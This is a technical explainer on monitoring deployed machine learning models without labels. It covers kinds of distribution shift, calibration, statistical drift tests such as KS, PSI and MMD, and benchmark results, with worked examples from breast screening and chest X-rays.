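# Label-free performance estimation and drift detection for deployed machine learning models

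## Why a deployed model's accuracy goes unmeasured, and the ways data can change

Label-free monitoring means checking a deployed machine learning model without the correct answers, known as labels, for its predictions. It is needed because labels often arrive months after the prediction, cost too much to collect routinely, or never arrive. It uses two kinds of tools. Drift detectors are statistical tests that compare the inputs a model now receives with those its developers used to validate it. Performance estimators try to infer the model's current accuracy from the confidence of its predictions or from how often several models disagree. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for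 surveillance after deployment.

### Labels that come late or not at all

In UK breast screening, for example, women have a mammogram about every three years, and two readers decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Google classifier that ran alongside the human readers at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, without affecting anyone's care. The classifier gave each set of images a cancer score, and a score above a threshold counted as a recommendation to recall.

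It is hard to find out whether a given recommendation was right. If the readers recall a woman, further tests show fairly soon whether she has cancer, but a missed cancer comes to light only when she develops symptoms or returns for her next screen. Kelly and colleagues therefore used 39 months of follow-up as the ground truth. They had this follow-up for 115,973 women, most of whom attended screening in 2015 and 2016, but could not have it for the live run.

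Measuring accuracy before all the labels arrive biases the result. Among the older cases, screening had found 876 cancers at the time, another 336 appeared between screens, and 789 turned up at the next screen. The classifier's sensitivity (the share of cancers it flagged) was 0.541 across all 2,001 cancers but 0.913 across the first 876. The difference comes only from leaving out the cancers that no reader had caught, so early labels are unrepresentative as well as few.

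Two weeks into the live run, the team had no outcomes yet, so they used the recall rate as a proxy. At one service the classifier would have recalled 11.3% of women where the first human reader recalled 3.8%, and at the other 12.3% against 5.3%. The team had set the threshold on images from 2016, and the 2023 images were different. After they adjusted it, the classifier's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The team could see from the recall rate that something had changed, but not how many cancers the classifier would miss at the new threshold. Even the early labels helped little, because there were only 73 screen-detected cancers among the 9,266 women in the live run.

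Labels can also arrive late in banking. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. A bank may confirm fraud only after an investigation or a chargeback, and a loan default becomes visible months after the lending decision. Paying experts to label recent cases is possible but expensive. Software can also extract labels from clinical notes, but Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) point out in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* that the drift affecting the model can also corrupt those labels. If clinicians write differently about some group of patients, and that group grows, the extracted labels become less accurate just when they are needed to check the model.

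### The set-up

X denotes an input (here, a set of mammograms), Y its correct label, and f the model, which stays fixed while it is in use. P(X, Y) is the joint distribution of inputs and labels under the conditions in which the developers validated the model, and Q(X, Y) is the joint distribution under current conditions.

The *reference data* are labelled pairs drawn from P that the developers did not use for training. The *deployment data* are inputs drawn from Q whose labels are missing or delayed. A monitoring team usually splits the deployment data into batches, such as one per day or week, and compares each batch with the reference data.

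Accuracy under P is the probability that f(X) = Y for a pair (X, Y) drawn from P, and the fraction of correct predictions in the reference data estimates it. Accuracy under Q is defined the same way, but calculating that fraction requires labels. An unlabelled batch provides only a sample from Q(X) and the outputs f computes from it. No method can recover the accuracy from these without an assumption about how Q relates to P.

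For a rare disease, accuracy is a crude measure. In the retrospective data of Kelly and colleagues, 98.3% of women had no cancer, so a classifier that recalled nobody would have been 98.3% accurate. Sensitivity is more informative, but it also cannot be measured without labels.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

A joint distribution P(X, Y) factors as either P(X) P(Y | X) or P(Y) P(X | Y). The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed.

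**Covariate shift** occurs when the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given an input stays the same: Q(X) ≠ P(X) and Q(Y | X) = P(Y | X). For the screening classifier, this would happen if more women with dense breast tissue attended, but any given image was as likely as before to show cancer.

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) counts a change of scanner as covariate shift too. Scanners certainly matter. In the older data of Kelly and colleagues, the classifier recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. But a new scanner fits the definition of covariate shift only if the same pattern of pixels means the same thing on both machines, which is not obvious. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker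 and Glocker, 2019) calls a change of scanner acquisition shift and distinguishes it from a change in the patients.

**Label shift** occurs when the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same, so Q(Y) ≠ P(Y) but Q(X | Y) = P(X | Y). For example, cancer may become more common among the women who attend screening, while cancers and healthy tissue look the same as before. Medical authors often call this prevalence shift.

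Label shift also changes P(Y | X), the probability of a label given the inputs. Suppose that half of all cancers show a certain pattern, that 1% of healthy women show it too, and that 8 women in 1,000 have cancer. By Bayes' rule, a woman with the pattern has a 29% chance of cancer. If the prevalence doubles to 16 in 1,000, her chance rises to 45%, even though the pattern is exactly as common in each group as before. Because those frequencies stay fixed, the new prevalence fully determines the new P(Y | X).

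**Concept shift** is a change in the probability of a label given an input, so that Q(Y | X) ≠ P(Y | X). The change can take any form. If pathologists stopped counting some low-grade lesion as cancer, the same image would get a different label than before. Castro and colleagues describe a milder version, in which hospitals use slightly different grading scales, and see no clear remedy other than recalibrating the labels or annotating again. Concept shift is also the hardest kind to notice because, as *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states, a detector without labels can pick it up only if the inputs change at the same time.

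A fault in the data pipeline can look like concept shift. Leest and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. A failed table join sets the activity count of many users to zero, although they listen as much as ever. Zero activity used to be a good sign that a user was about to leave, but in the faulty records it no longer is. The relation between the recorded inputs and the labels has changed although the customers have not, so the fix is to repair the join rather than retrain the model.

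In practice, several kinds of change tend to occur together. Kelly and colleagues attribute the gap between their 2016 and 2023 data to new machines, higher specificity among human readers, and differences in case mix. Identifying the causes matters because they need different remedies. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a correction designed for changed prevalence can badly damage a model's calibration when the real cause is a change in the images.

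Papers define drift terms differently. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, use "concept drift" for any change in the distribution that generates the data. They report that others use the term only for a change in P(Y | X), also called "real drift", and contrast it with "virtual drift", a change in P(X). Dolin and colleagues also require that the inputs stay the same. *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) allows real drift with or without a change in the inputs, and lists "class drift" and "concept shift" as synonyms. Here, *drift* means any change over time in the distribution of deployment data relative to reference data, and *concept shift* means a change in P(Y | X), whether or not the inputs also change.

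### Calibration

Most classifiers assign a probability to each possible label. The model's *confidence* is the probability it assigns to the label it predicts. *Calibration* is how closely these probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be right. If only 65 are right, the model is overconfident.

If a model is calibrated on a batch of predictions, a team can estimate its accuracy on that batch without labels. Suppose the batch has 1,000 predictions, 600 with 95% confidence and 400 with 70%. If the model is calibrated on them, about 570 of the first group and 280 of the second are correct, so its accuracy is about 85%. But a team can verify calibration only on the reference data, where it has labels, and drift can destroy calibration. In the Bayes example above, a model calibrated at the old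 prevalence assigns a 29% chance of cancer to women with the pattern. It still assigns 29% after the prevalence has doubled, when the correct figure is 45%.

A model can lose calibration and still rank cases well. Kelly and colleagues measured ranking by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. The AUC was 0.98 both on the older images and in the live run, where the original threshold produced far too many recalls. A given score no longer indicated the same likelihood of cancer as it had in 2016.

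A model can be well calibrated and still not be useful. If 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, a model that gives every woman a 0.8% chance of having it is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot distinguish the women who have cancer from those who don't.

### Reliability claims and the operational profile

Before a hospital relies on a classifier, somebody has to argue that it fails rarely enough. A *reliability claim* puts this in a testable form: the failure probability under a given operational profile is below a bound, with stated confidence. One might claim, for instance, that the chance of misclassifying the next mammogram at these sites is below 6%, with 95% confidence. (How low the bound should be depends on what a failure costs in the system around the model.)

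The *operational profile* is the distribution of situations and inputs that a system meets in use. The term comes from software engineering, and Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, carry it over to classifiers. Let Op(x) be the probability density that x is the next input, and let I(x) equal 1 if the model misclassifies x and 0 otherwise. The probability of misclassification per random input is then

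λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx.

λ is the share of the operational profile that falls on inputs the model gets wrong, so a value of λ is meaningful only for a specific profile.

The scanner figures illustrate how much the profile can matter. They measure recall rather than failure, but the arithmetic is the same. About 94% of the cases that Kelly and colleagues compared came from the older Hologic machine and 6% from the newer one, for a combined recall rate of 6.6%. An even split would give 8.6%, and the newer machine alone 10.9%. A claim that the rate stays below 8% would be true at a hospital with the first mix and false at hospitals with the other two, even if all three used the same model.

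Concept shift undermines a claim by changing which inputs count as misclassified, I(x), and it can leave the operational profile, Op(x), unchanged. A team that monitors only the operational profile would then miss the shift.

### Three questions, and a fourth that is separate

A monitoring team can ask whether the inputs have changed, what the model's accuracy is now, and whether evidence still supports the claim that the model is reliable. These questions are easy to confuse, but answering one does not answer the others.

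Dolin and colleagues use separate statistical tests to detect a change in the data distribution and a fall in performance. The first test's null hypothesis is that the two distributions are equal. The second's is that performance has fallen by no more than a tolerance τ, which the user sets according to what would matter clinically. A shift that lowers performance by more than τ is a *harmful shift*, and many shifts are not harmful. Kore and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken in a Canadian hospital system before and after COVID-19 arrived. A detector that combined the images with the model's outputs picked up the first wave after some delay, while the model's average AUC over 14 findings barely moved. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should report separately whether a change is detectable, whether it affects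 anything the classifier uses, and whether it worsens a particular measure of performance.

The third question concerns evidence. An estimate that current accuracy is 94% is a single number that depends on an assumption about Q, but supporting the claim requires a bound with stated confidence for the present operational profile. The claim can also lose its support while the model still works well. For example, if every site switched to a scanner that was not in the reference data, the original evidence would no longer cover the conditions of use.

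All three questions are about batches. Judging whether a single input is unusual is a different task, usually called outlier or out-of-distribution detection. The screening system did this with simple rules that automatically set aside women with breast implants and examinations with missing views. Such a check can pass every image in a batch that has shifted badly. For example, if the share of women with dense tissue rises from 40% to 60%, each image is still of a familiar type. One corrupted file among a week's thousand should fail the check, but it hardly changes the distribution. An unusual case can go to a human reader while the rest of the week's results stand, but a shifted batch casts doubt on the threshold that the system applied to every woman in it.

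## Testing whether deployment inputs differ from reference inputs

Any two batches of mammograms differ, even if they come from the same clinic in the same month. A *two-sample test* measures how far apart two samples are and gives the probability that chance alone would put them at least that far apart.

Every such test has four steps. The team chooses a representation, the set of numbers that describes each case. It computes a statistic that measures the distance between the reference data and the deployment batch. It converts the statistic into a p-value, the probability of a distance at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. Finally, it raises an alarm if the p-value is below a significance level fixed in advance, usually 5%. At that level, the test raises a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and false alarms add up if the team repeats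 the test every week.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on one feature

Suppose a screening service wants to check whether breast density has changed among the women who attend. The representation is one number per woman, the percentage of dense tissue. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two samples:

D = sup_z |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|.

Here F_P(z) is the share of reference cases with a value of z or less, and F_Q(z) is the corresponding share in the deployment batch. If 60% of 500 reference women have a density of 30% or less, compared with 50% of 500 women in the latest batch, and this is the largest gap at any density, then D = 0.10.

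For samples of n and m cases, the p-value is approximately 2 exp(−2D²nm/(n + m)). In the example, nm/(n + m) is 250, so the p-value is 2e⁻⁵, or about 0.013. This is below 0.05, so the service raises an alarm.

The same formula gives the critical distance, the smallest D that raises an alarm at significance level α:

D_α = √(−½ ln(α/2)) × √((n + m)/(nm)).

With α = 0.05 and 500 cases on each side, this is 1.358 × 0.0632, or about 0.086.

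A service that monitors ten features runs ten tests. If the features are independent and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The Bonferroni correction brings it back to 5% or less by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so a feature now raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.005. The critical distance rises to about 0.11, so the density gap of 0.10 no longer raises an alarm. The correction is valid for any dependence between features, but it is stricter than necessary when they are correlated.

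Large samples cause the opposite problem. With 100,000 cases on each side, the critical distance for a single feature is about 0.006. The service would raise an alarm if the share of women with a density of 30% or less fell from 60% to 59.3%, a change that is unlikely to matter. A low p-value is strong evidence that some difference exists, but the difference may be tiny.

In *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*, Soukup, Plny and colleagues (2025) found that the KS test marked too many features of internet traffic as drifted when it was given more than roughly a thousand samples. They kept it for individual classes of traffic, which had fewer than a thousand samples a day, and used the Wasserstein distance for the data as a whole. This is the average distance the values in one sample would have to move to turn it into the other, so it measures the size of a change. They then averaged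 the distances over all features, weighting each by its importance to the classifier, so that a feature the model hardly uses adds little. However, somebody has to choose a threshold for the distance, and a threshold chosen by judgement has no known false alarm rate.

### Categories, and the population stability index

Some features have no natural order, such as the make of scanner or the label a model predicts. For these, a team can use the chi-squared test. It arranges the counts in a table with one row per sample and one column per category. O_ij is the observed count in a cell, and E_ij is the count expected if both samples had the same proportions, which is the row total times the column total divided by the grand total. The statistic is

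X² = Σ_i Σ_j (O_ij − E_ij)²/E_ij,

and with C categories it follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom when nothing has changed. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes its use on the information stored with each scan, such as the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray.

For example, suppose three scanners produced 40%, 40% and 20% of the reference images and now produce 30%, 40% and 30% of the deployment images. With 500 images in each set, X² is 17.1 and the p-value is 0.0002. With 50 in each set, X² is 1.7 and the p-value is 0.42. The change in proportions is the same, but the test cannot distinguish it from chance with the smaller samples.

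The population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, ignores sample size. If p_j and q_j are the shares of the reference and deployment data in category j,

PSI = Σ_j (q_j − p_j) ln(q_j/p_j).

For a continuous feature, the team first divides the range into bins. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 is negligible and one above 0.25 is large. In the scanner example, the PSI is 0.069 whether there are 50 images or 50,000, so the shift is negligible by this rule even when the chi-squared test gives very strong evidence that the mix has changed.

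PSI is above zero even without drift, because sampled proportions never match exactly. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) reports an average PSI of 0.009 over 20 simulated features that had not changed. With B bins and samples of n and m cases, the average PSI under no change is roughly (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m). With ten bins, this is 0.036 for two samples of 500 cases and 0.36 for two samples of 50. A small clinic comparing samples of 50 cases with ten bins and the usual cut-offs would therefore often find "large" drift where there was none.

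### Testing many features together

Tests on single features cannot detect a change in how the features relate to each other. Suppose older women in the reference data tend to have less dense breasts, and in deployment this link disappears while the distributions of age and density each stay the same. A KS test on either feature would miss the change. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments by Hinder and colleagues in which feature-by-feature KS tests performed close to chance when only the correlation between features changed, while kernel tests did better.

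A kernel k(x, y) is a measure of similarity between two cases. A common choice is exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and a usual default is the median distance between cases. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares the similarity within each sample with the similarity between samples:

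MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from the reference distribution and y and y′ from the deployment distribution. If the distributions are the same, a reference case is on average as similar to a deployment case as to another reference case, and MMD² is zero. With the kernel above, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. To estimate MMD², the team replaces each expectation with an average over pairs of cases, leaving out the pairing of a case with itself.

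The distribution of this estimate under no change depends on the data, so there is no general table of critical values. A permutation test doesn't need one. Badea and colleagues computed an approximate MMD² between 200 reference chest X-rays and 200 from the monitored set. They then pooled the 400 images, divided them at random into two groups of 200, and recomputed the statistic, repeating this 999 times. If nothing has changed, the original division is equivalent to a random one. The p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + 999), where b is the number of random divisions with a statistic at least as large as the original. If b is 11, for example, the p-value is 0.012. When they checked the method on unaltered images, each set of 30 tests produced one or two false alarms, about what is expected at a 5% level.

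MMD becomes slow on large samples because it compares every pair of cases. Two samples of 10,000 require about 200 million similarities, and a permutation test adds them up again for each shuffle. Random Fourier features reduce the computation by converting each case into a few hundred randomly chosen cosine functions of its features. The squared distance between the two samples' averages of these functions approximates MMD², and the work grows in proportion to the number of cases. In simulated data with 768 features, *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* found that 500 random features led to the same decisions as exact MMD under no drift, mild drift and severe drift. With no drift, the approximate value was 0.039 while the exact value was zero, so a threshold set for exact MMD would not carry over. A permutation test avoids this problem because the shuffled samples have the same bias.

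A *classifier two-sample test* trains a new model to tell the two samples apart. The team labels every reference case 0 and every deployment case 1, trains this domain classifier on half of each sample, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the distributions are the same, it can only guess. With equal numbers from each side, the number it gets right out of N held-out cases then follows a binomial distribution with probability ½:

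accuracy × N ~ Bin(N, ½).

At the 5% level, an accuracy of about 57% on 200 held-out cases is enough to raise an alarm, as is about 53% on 1,000. The test needs no diagnoses, because the labels 0 and 1 record only where a case came from. To look for the cause of an alarm, the team can examine the cases that the classifier most confidently assigns to deployment.

### Why high dimension weakens the tests

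Even the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, have 3,072 pixel values each. A KS test on each value, with the Bonferroni correction, requires a p-value below 0.000016. With 500 images in each sample, the correction raises the critical distance from 0.086 to about 0.15. A change that is obvious to a person, such as objects appearing at a new angle, can easily stay below that distance at every pixel.

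A test on all the pixels together has a different problem, because every pixel that has not shifted adds random variation that can hide a shift in the others. Suppose each case has d independent features, all normally distributed with variance 1. The squared distance between two cases then averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). If the mean of one feature shifts by 1 in deployment, the average squared distance between a reference case and a deployment case rises by 1. The standard deviation of that squared distance is about 9 with 10 features and about 157 with 3,072, so the same shift is much harder to detect with more features. Larger samples average out some of this variation.

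Most detectors for images compress each input to a few dozen numbers before testing. Principal component analysis does this by keeping the directions along which the data vary most. A random projection keeps randomly chosen combinations of the features. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress an image and reconstruct it, and the detector tests the compressed version.

Compression can hide a shift, because many different inputs have the same compressed version. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) note in *Failing Loudly* that one can easily construct a shift that changes the inputs but leaves the compressed data unchanged. They suspect that such shifts rarely arise by accident, and they do not offer their method as a defence against an attacker.

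Badea and colleagues constructed feature changes that some drift tests miss. They reduced the 1,024 internal features of two chest X-ray classifiers to 64 principal components, then altered the features in a direction outside those 64. A test on the components raised no alarm in any of six trials. When they instead altered the features in directions that each classifier's final layer ignores, the test on the components raised an alarm in all six trials, but a test on five of each classifier's outputs raised none.

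### Black box shift detection

Despite that result, testing a classifier's outputs is reasonable because the classifier has already learned to compress an image into a few numbers that matter for its task. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) use this to detect label shift in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. Their method needs only the model's predictions, not access to its internals.

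Let C_ij be the probability that the model predicts label i when the correct label is j. These probabilities form the model's confusion matrix, and the team can estimate them from the reference data. Under label shift, the inputs within each class keep their distribution, so C_ij stays the same. The frequency of each prediction in deployment is then

Q(f(X) = i) = Σ_j C_ij Q(Y = j).

When the matrix is invertible, the prediction frequencies change if and only if the label frequencies change. The team can therefore test for a change in label frequencies without having any labels.

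Suppose a screening model flags 80% of women with cancer and 10% of healthy women. If a share π of women have cancer, the model flags a share 0.10 + 0.70π of all women. The flag rate rises with π even if the model is inaccurate and badly calibrated. The method fails only if the model flags both groups equally often, because then the matrix is not invertible and the flag rate does not depend on π. The London screening team that monitored its recall rate used an informal version of this idea.

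The theory guarantees that the flag rate will change, but the change may be small. If the prevalence of cancer doubles from 1% to 2%, the model's flag rate rises from 10.7% to 11.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the 5% significance level, the service would need about 31,000 women in each sample.

*Black box shift detection* has two common versions. One counts the predicted labels and applies a chi-squared test. The other uses the softmax outputs, which are the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible labels, and runs a KS test for each label with a Bonferroni correction. The softmax version keeps more information. For example, if the typical probability of the predicted label falls from 99% to 80%, the softmax outputs change even if every predicted label stays the same.

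For shifts other than label shift, the theory gives no guarantee, so the case for black box shift detection there rests on experiments.

### How many simulated shifts the tests detected

Rabanser and colleagues ran the best-known comparison, published at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2019. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and simulated ten kinds of shift, including random noise, rotated and enlarged images, and missing examples of one class. For most kinds, they set the share of affected images to 10%, 50% or 100%. They ran each test at the 5% significance level on five random splits of the data, using 10 to 10,000 images from the shifted set. The table gives the share of shifts detected.

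| Representation and test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, KS tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, KS tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Predicted labels, chi-squared test | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier, binomial test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

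The softmax outputs did best overall, although many of the shifts were not label shifts. Separate KS tests also did well compared with MMD, despite the heavy correction for multiple testing. The domain classifier did poorly on small samples, which is not surprising because with 100 shifted images it had only 50 to learn from and 50 for the test.

The averages depend on the mix of shifts that Rabanser and colleagues chose, so 47% is not the chance of detecting a shift in a given hospital. Detection rates varied widely between shifts. When the shifted set contained only images of one class, some of them also rotated or enlarged, the softmax test detected the shift every time with 20 or more images. With 10,000 images, it detected the weakest noise only 10% of the time and medium noise 37% of the time.

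Shifts that removed examples of one class were also hard to detect. The softmax test found 7% of them with 100 images, 33% with 500, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. Black box shift detection was designed for pure label shifts like these, but they change the softmax outputs too little for the KS test to detect reliably in small samples. In a balanced set of ten classes, each class makes up 10% of the images. Removing a tenth of one class reduces its share to 9.1%, removing half reduces it to 5.3%, and removing all of it reduces it to zero. If the classifier is accurate, the largest gaps in the softmax outputs are therefore about 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. With 10,000 reference images and the correction for ten classes, the critical distance is 0.12 for 200 images, 0.08 for 500, 0.06 for 1,000 and 0.02 for 10,000. The test should therefore start to detect the complete removal of a class at around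 500 images and the removal of half somewhere above 1,000, and should still miss the removal of a tenth at 10,000. This fits well with the reported detection rates of about a third at 500 and 1,000 images and about two thirds at 10,000.

Pullu and colleagues reproduced part of the benchmark in October 2026. Their detection rates for KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random projections and MMD on raw pixels differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. This supports the benchmark in general, but they did not repeat the softmax test, the best performer in the original study. Their breakdown suggests one reason why outputs can be a good representation. Adversarial images contain tiny pixel changes designed to make a classifier go wrong. On adversarial versions of CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images, both kinds of KS test detected none of the shifts and MMD detected 7%. In the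 original study, which averaged over both image collections, the softmax test detected 83% of adversarial shifts at that sample size.

Rabanser and colleagues also found a shift that nobody had simulated, between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, which are supposed to be random samples from the same source. Many of the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigned to the test set were sixes. On average, the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A direct comparison of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, although the difference did not hurt the digit classifier's performance.

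### Medical images and learned kernels

The ranking looks different when the domain classifier has more data. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, compared three detectors on 130,486 photographs of the retina. One was a domain classifier, and another was the softmax version of black box shift detection. The third was MMD with a learned kernel, in which a neural network f converts each image into 128 features and the kernel combines similarity in those features with similarity in the original pixels:

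k(x, y) = [(1 − δ) g_a(f(x), f(y)) + δ] g_b(x, y).

Here g_a and g_b are kernels of the exponential type described above, and δ sets the balance between them. Training adjusts the network to maximize MMD between the two samples. The test then has to use images not used in training, because a kernel trained to separate two samples will detect some difference between them even if it is due to chance.

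The domain classifier did best overall. In one experiment, the reference data contained images of adequate, good and excellent quality, and the deployment data contained only adequate ones. After training on 1,000 images, the classifier detected this difference 81% of the time with 100 test images and every time with 500. The learned kernel detected it 42% of the time with 500. Koch and colleagues ran the kernel on smaller images to save memory, but a domain classifier given the same small images still detected the difference 98% of the time. They had expected the kernel to do better, because it had done so in an earlier study on simpler data. They suspect the classifier did better because researchers have more practice training classifiers.

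Detection depends heavily on the quality of the domain classifier. When Koch and colleagues replaced their 50-layer network with a shallow one, its detection rate for the quality shift with 500 test images fell from 100% to 18%. For a shift to female patients only, the large network needed 30,000 training images to reach 79%, and the other methods failed. People cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, so the relevant signal is faint. The softmax test was weaker on most shifts, but it needs no training on deployment data and can start with the first batch.

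Detecting a small shift can also require many cases in other medical data. In the Canadian chest X-rays, Kore and colleagues increased the proportion of men step by step and applied MMD to a combination of autoencoder features and model outputs. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 only after an increase of 40%. A large hospital might collect 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small one could need months. The increase needed for an alarm also varied by age group. With 4,000 images, it was 5% for patients aged 18 to 35 and 30% for patients aged 65 and over, and Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference.

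Badea and colleagues tested stronger changes to the images, such as blur, noise, rotation and altered contrast. With only 200 images on each side, MMD on the classifiers' internal features raised an alarm for 97% of these conditions, against 52% for MMD on the five outputs. This is consistent with the older benchmark, which compared outputs with pixels and compressed pixels but did not test a classifier's internal features. A team with access to those features should therefore not assume that the outputs are the most sensitive choice, although it may not want alarms for changes that barely affect the outputs.

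### Embeddings from pretrained networks

Much recent work tests embeddings, the features that a trained network computes for an input, instead of raw data. A common benchmark task is to distinguish CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-10.1, a later test set that was intended to match the original but on which classifiers tend to score lower. *AutoSciDACT* (2025) trained a network to produce embeddings for this task. Its test separated the two sets by more than 10 standard deviations with most kernel widths, but by only 2.2 with the narrowest kernel. The result can therefore depend heavily on the kernel width, which the user chooses. Some newer methods combine several kernels to reduce this dependence. *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding* (2025) compares a new kernel test with such methods on the same two image sets and reports that the new test performs strongly.

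For tabular data, *TabMF* (2026) uses foundation models (large networks pretrained on many datasets) to produce one embedding for an entire dataset. Across nine prediction tasks, it compared the distance between the original and shifted datasets with the average accuracy loss reported in earlier work. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean that both ranked the tasks identically. A simpler embedding reached 0.85, but this difference means little with only nine tasks, and *TabMF* does not claim that one embedding is better than another. The distance also has no p-value, so a team would still have to decide how large a distance is too large.

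Very small batches can be enough to detect a large shift. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and then tested embeddings of photographs from other collections for shift. On one of these collections, the accuracy of the smallest network fell from 98% to 84%. The Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distributions instead of taking the largest gap, had consistently high detection rates for this shift even with 16 photographs at a time. Another method, based on the Hellinger distance between histograms, needed considerably more photographs. The results also varied with the network and the shift, so a test that works well in one application may not work well in another. Users also need to know a test's false alarm rate,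 because a test that always raises an alarm would have a perfect detection rate.

### A test on 137.5 million rows

This happened to several detectors in the main experiment of Pullu and colleagues. They used a table of about 137.5 million rows that feeds the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. The table had no real outcomes, so they constructed a label from the data. At first, a row was positive if the images of a product collection resembled those of the item the collection was based on. From a certain point on, the label depended partly on similarity in the text. They left the other columns unchanged. They divided the table into 50 consecutive blocks and compared each with a fixed reference sample, using ten columns and the constructed label.

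In the stronger version of the experiment, between 5% and 10% of all labels changed. MMD with random Fourier features raised an alarm in 80.4% of the blocks with drift and 3.2% of those without. In the weaker version, where less than 0.6% of labels changed, the method detected no drift. The experiment tested no levels in between, so it is unknown how large the change must be for the method to detect it.

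The 3.2% false alarm rate is also less informative than it looks. Pullu and colleagues set the alarm threshold using 29 blocks without drift, then used some of the same blocks to calculate the false alarm rate. The rate corresponds to one alarm in each run, apparently always for the same block. They found that this block's product collections were 19% larger than the reference average and less similar to their source items, so the test had detected a real difference in the data, though not the one they had introduced.

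KS tests on the individual columns raised an alarm for every block, with or without drift, because of two columns of identification numbers. The reference sample and the blocks came from different parts of the data, so the KS distance for these columns was about 0.20 regardless of drift, while the critical distance for samples of this size is about 0.02. The drift in the label produced a distance of about 0.06, which would have been enough for an alarm on its own. Removing the identification columns or drawing both samples in the same way might have solved the problem, but Pullu and colleagues tried neither. Exact MMD on small subsamples did hardly better, raising alarms for 98% of the blocks without drift. They suspect that the kernel width varied too much from block to block.

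A team without labels could not have used the successful test in this form, because the test compared data that included the constructed label. The experiment changed only that label, so a monitor limited to the other ten columns could not have detected the drift.

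## False alarms and sequential monitoring when tests are repeated

A 5% significance level applies to a single test, but a monitoring team repeats the test every day. If nothing has changed and the days are independent, the chance of 30 days without an alarm is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. The team has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a month and should expect about 18 in a year.

Testing many features makes this worse. With 14 independent features, each tested at 5%, the chance of a false alarm on any given day is 51%. A Bonferroni correction brings the daily chance back to 5%, but the chance over 30 days is still 79%. To hold the whole month to 5%, the team would have to correct for 14 × 30 tests and require a p-value below 0.00012, and they would then miss many real shifts. Monitoring also usually has no end date, so the team doesn't know how many tests to correct for. *Causal Parametric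 Drift Simulation* (2026) compared 22 features at every step and got sporadic alerts before any drift had begun. Once drift began, the alerts did not track its size.

### The population stability index on small batches

Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, pointed out that the usual cut-offs for the population stability index (PSI) do not correspond to any error rate. Small samples also raise PSI when there is no drift. With 10 bins, 50 cases and a very large reference set, PSI then averages 9/50 = 0.18.

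Many teams set the alarm at a population stability index (PSI) of 0.2. When nothing has changed, PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where B is the number of bins and n and m are the sample sizes. By this approximation, the PSI of a feature with 50 cases a day exceeds 0.2 on 35% of days without drift, and at least one of 14 such independent features exceeds it on 99.8% of days.

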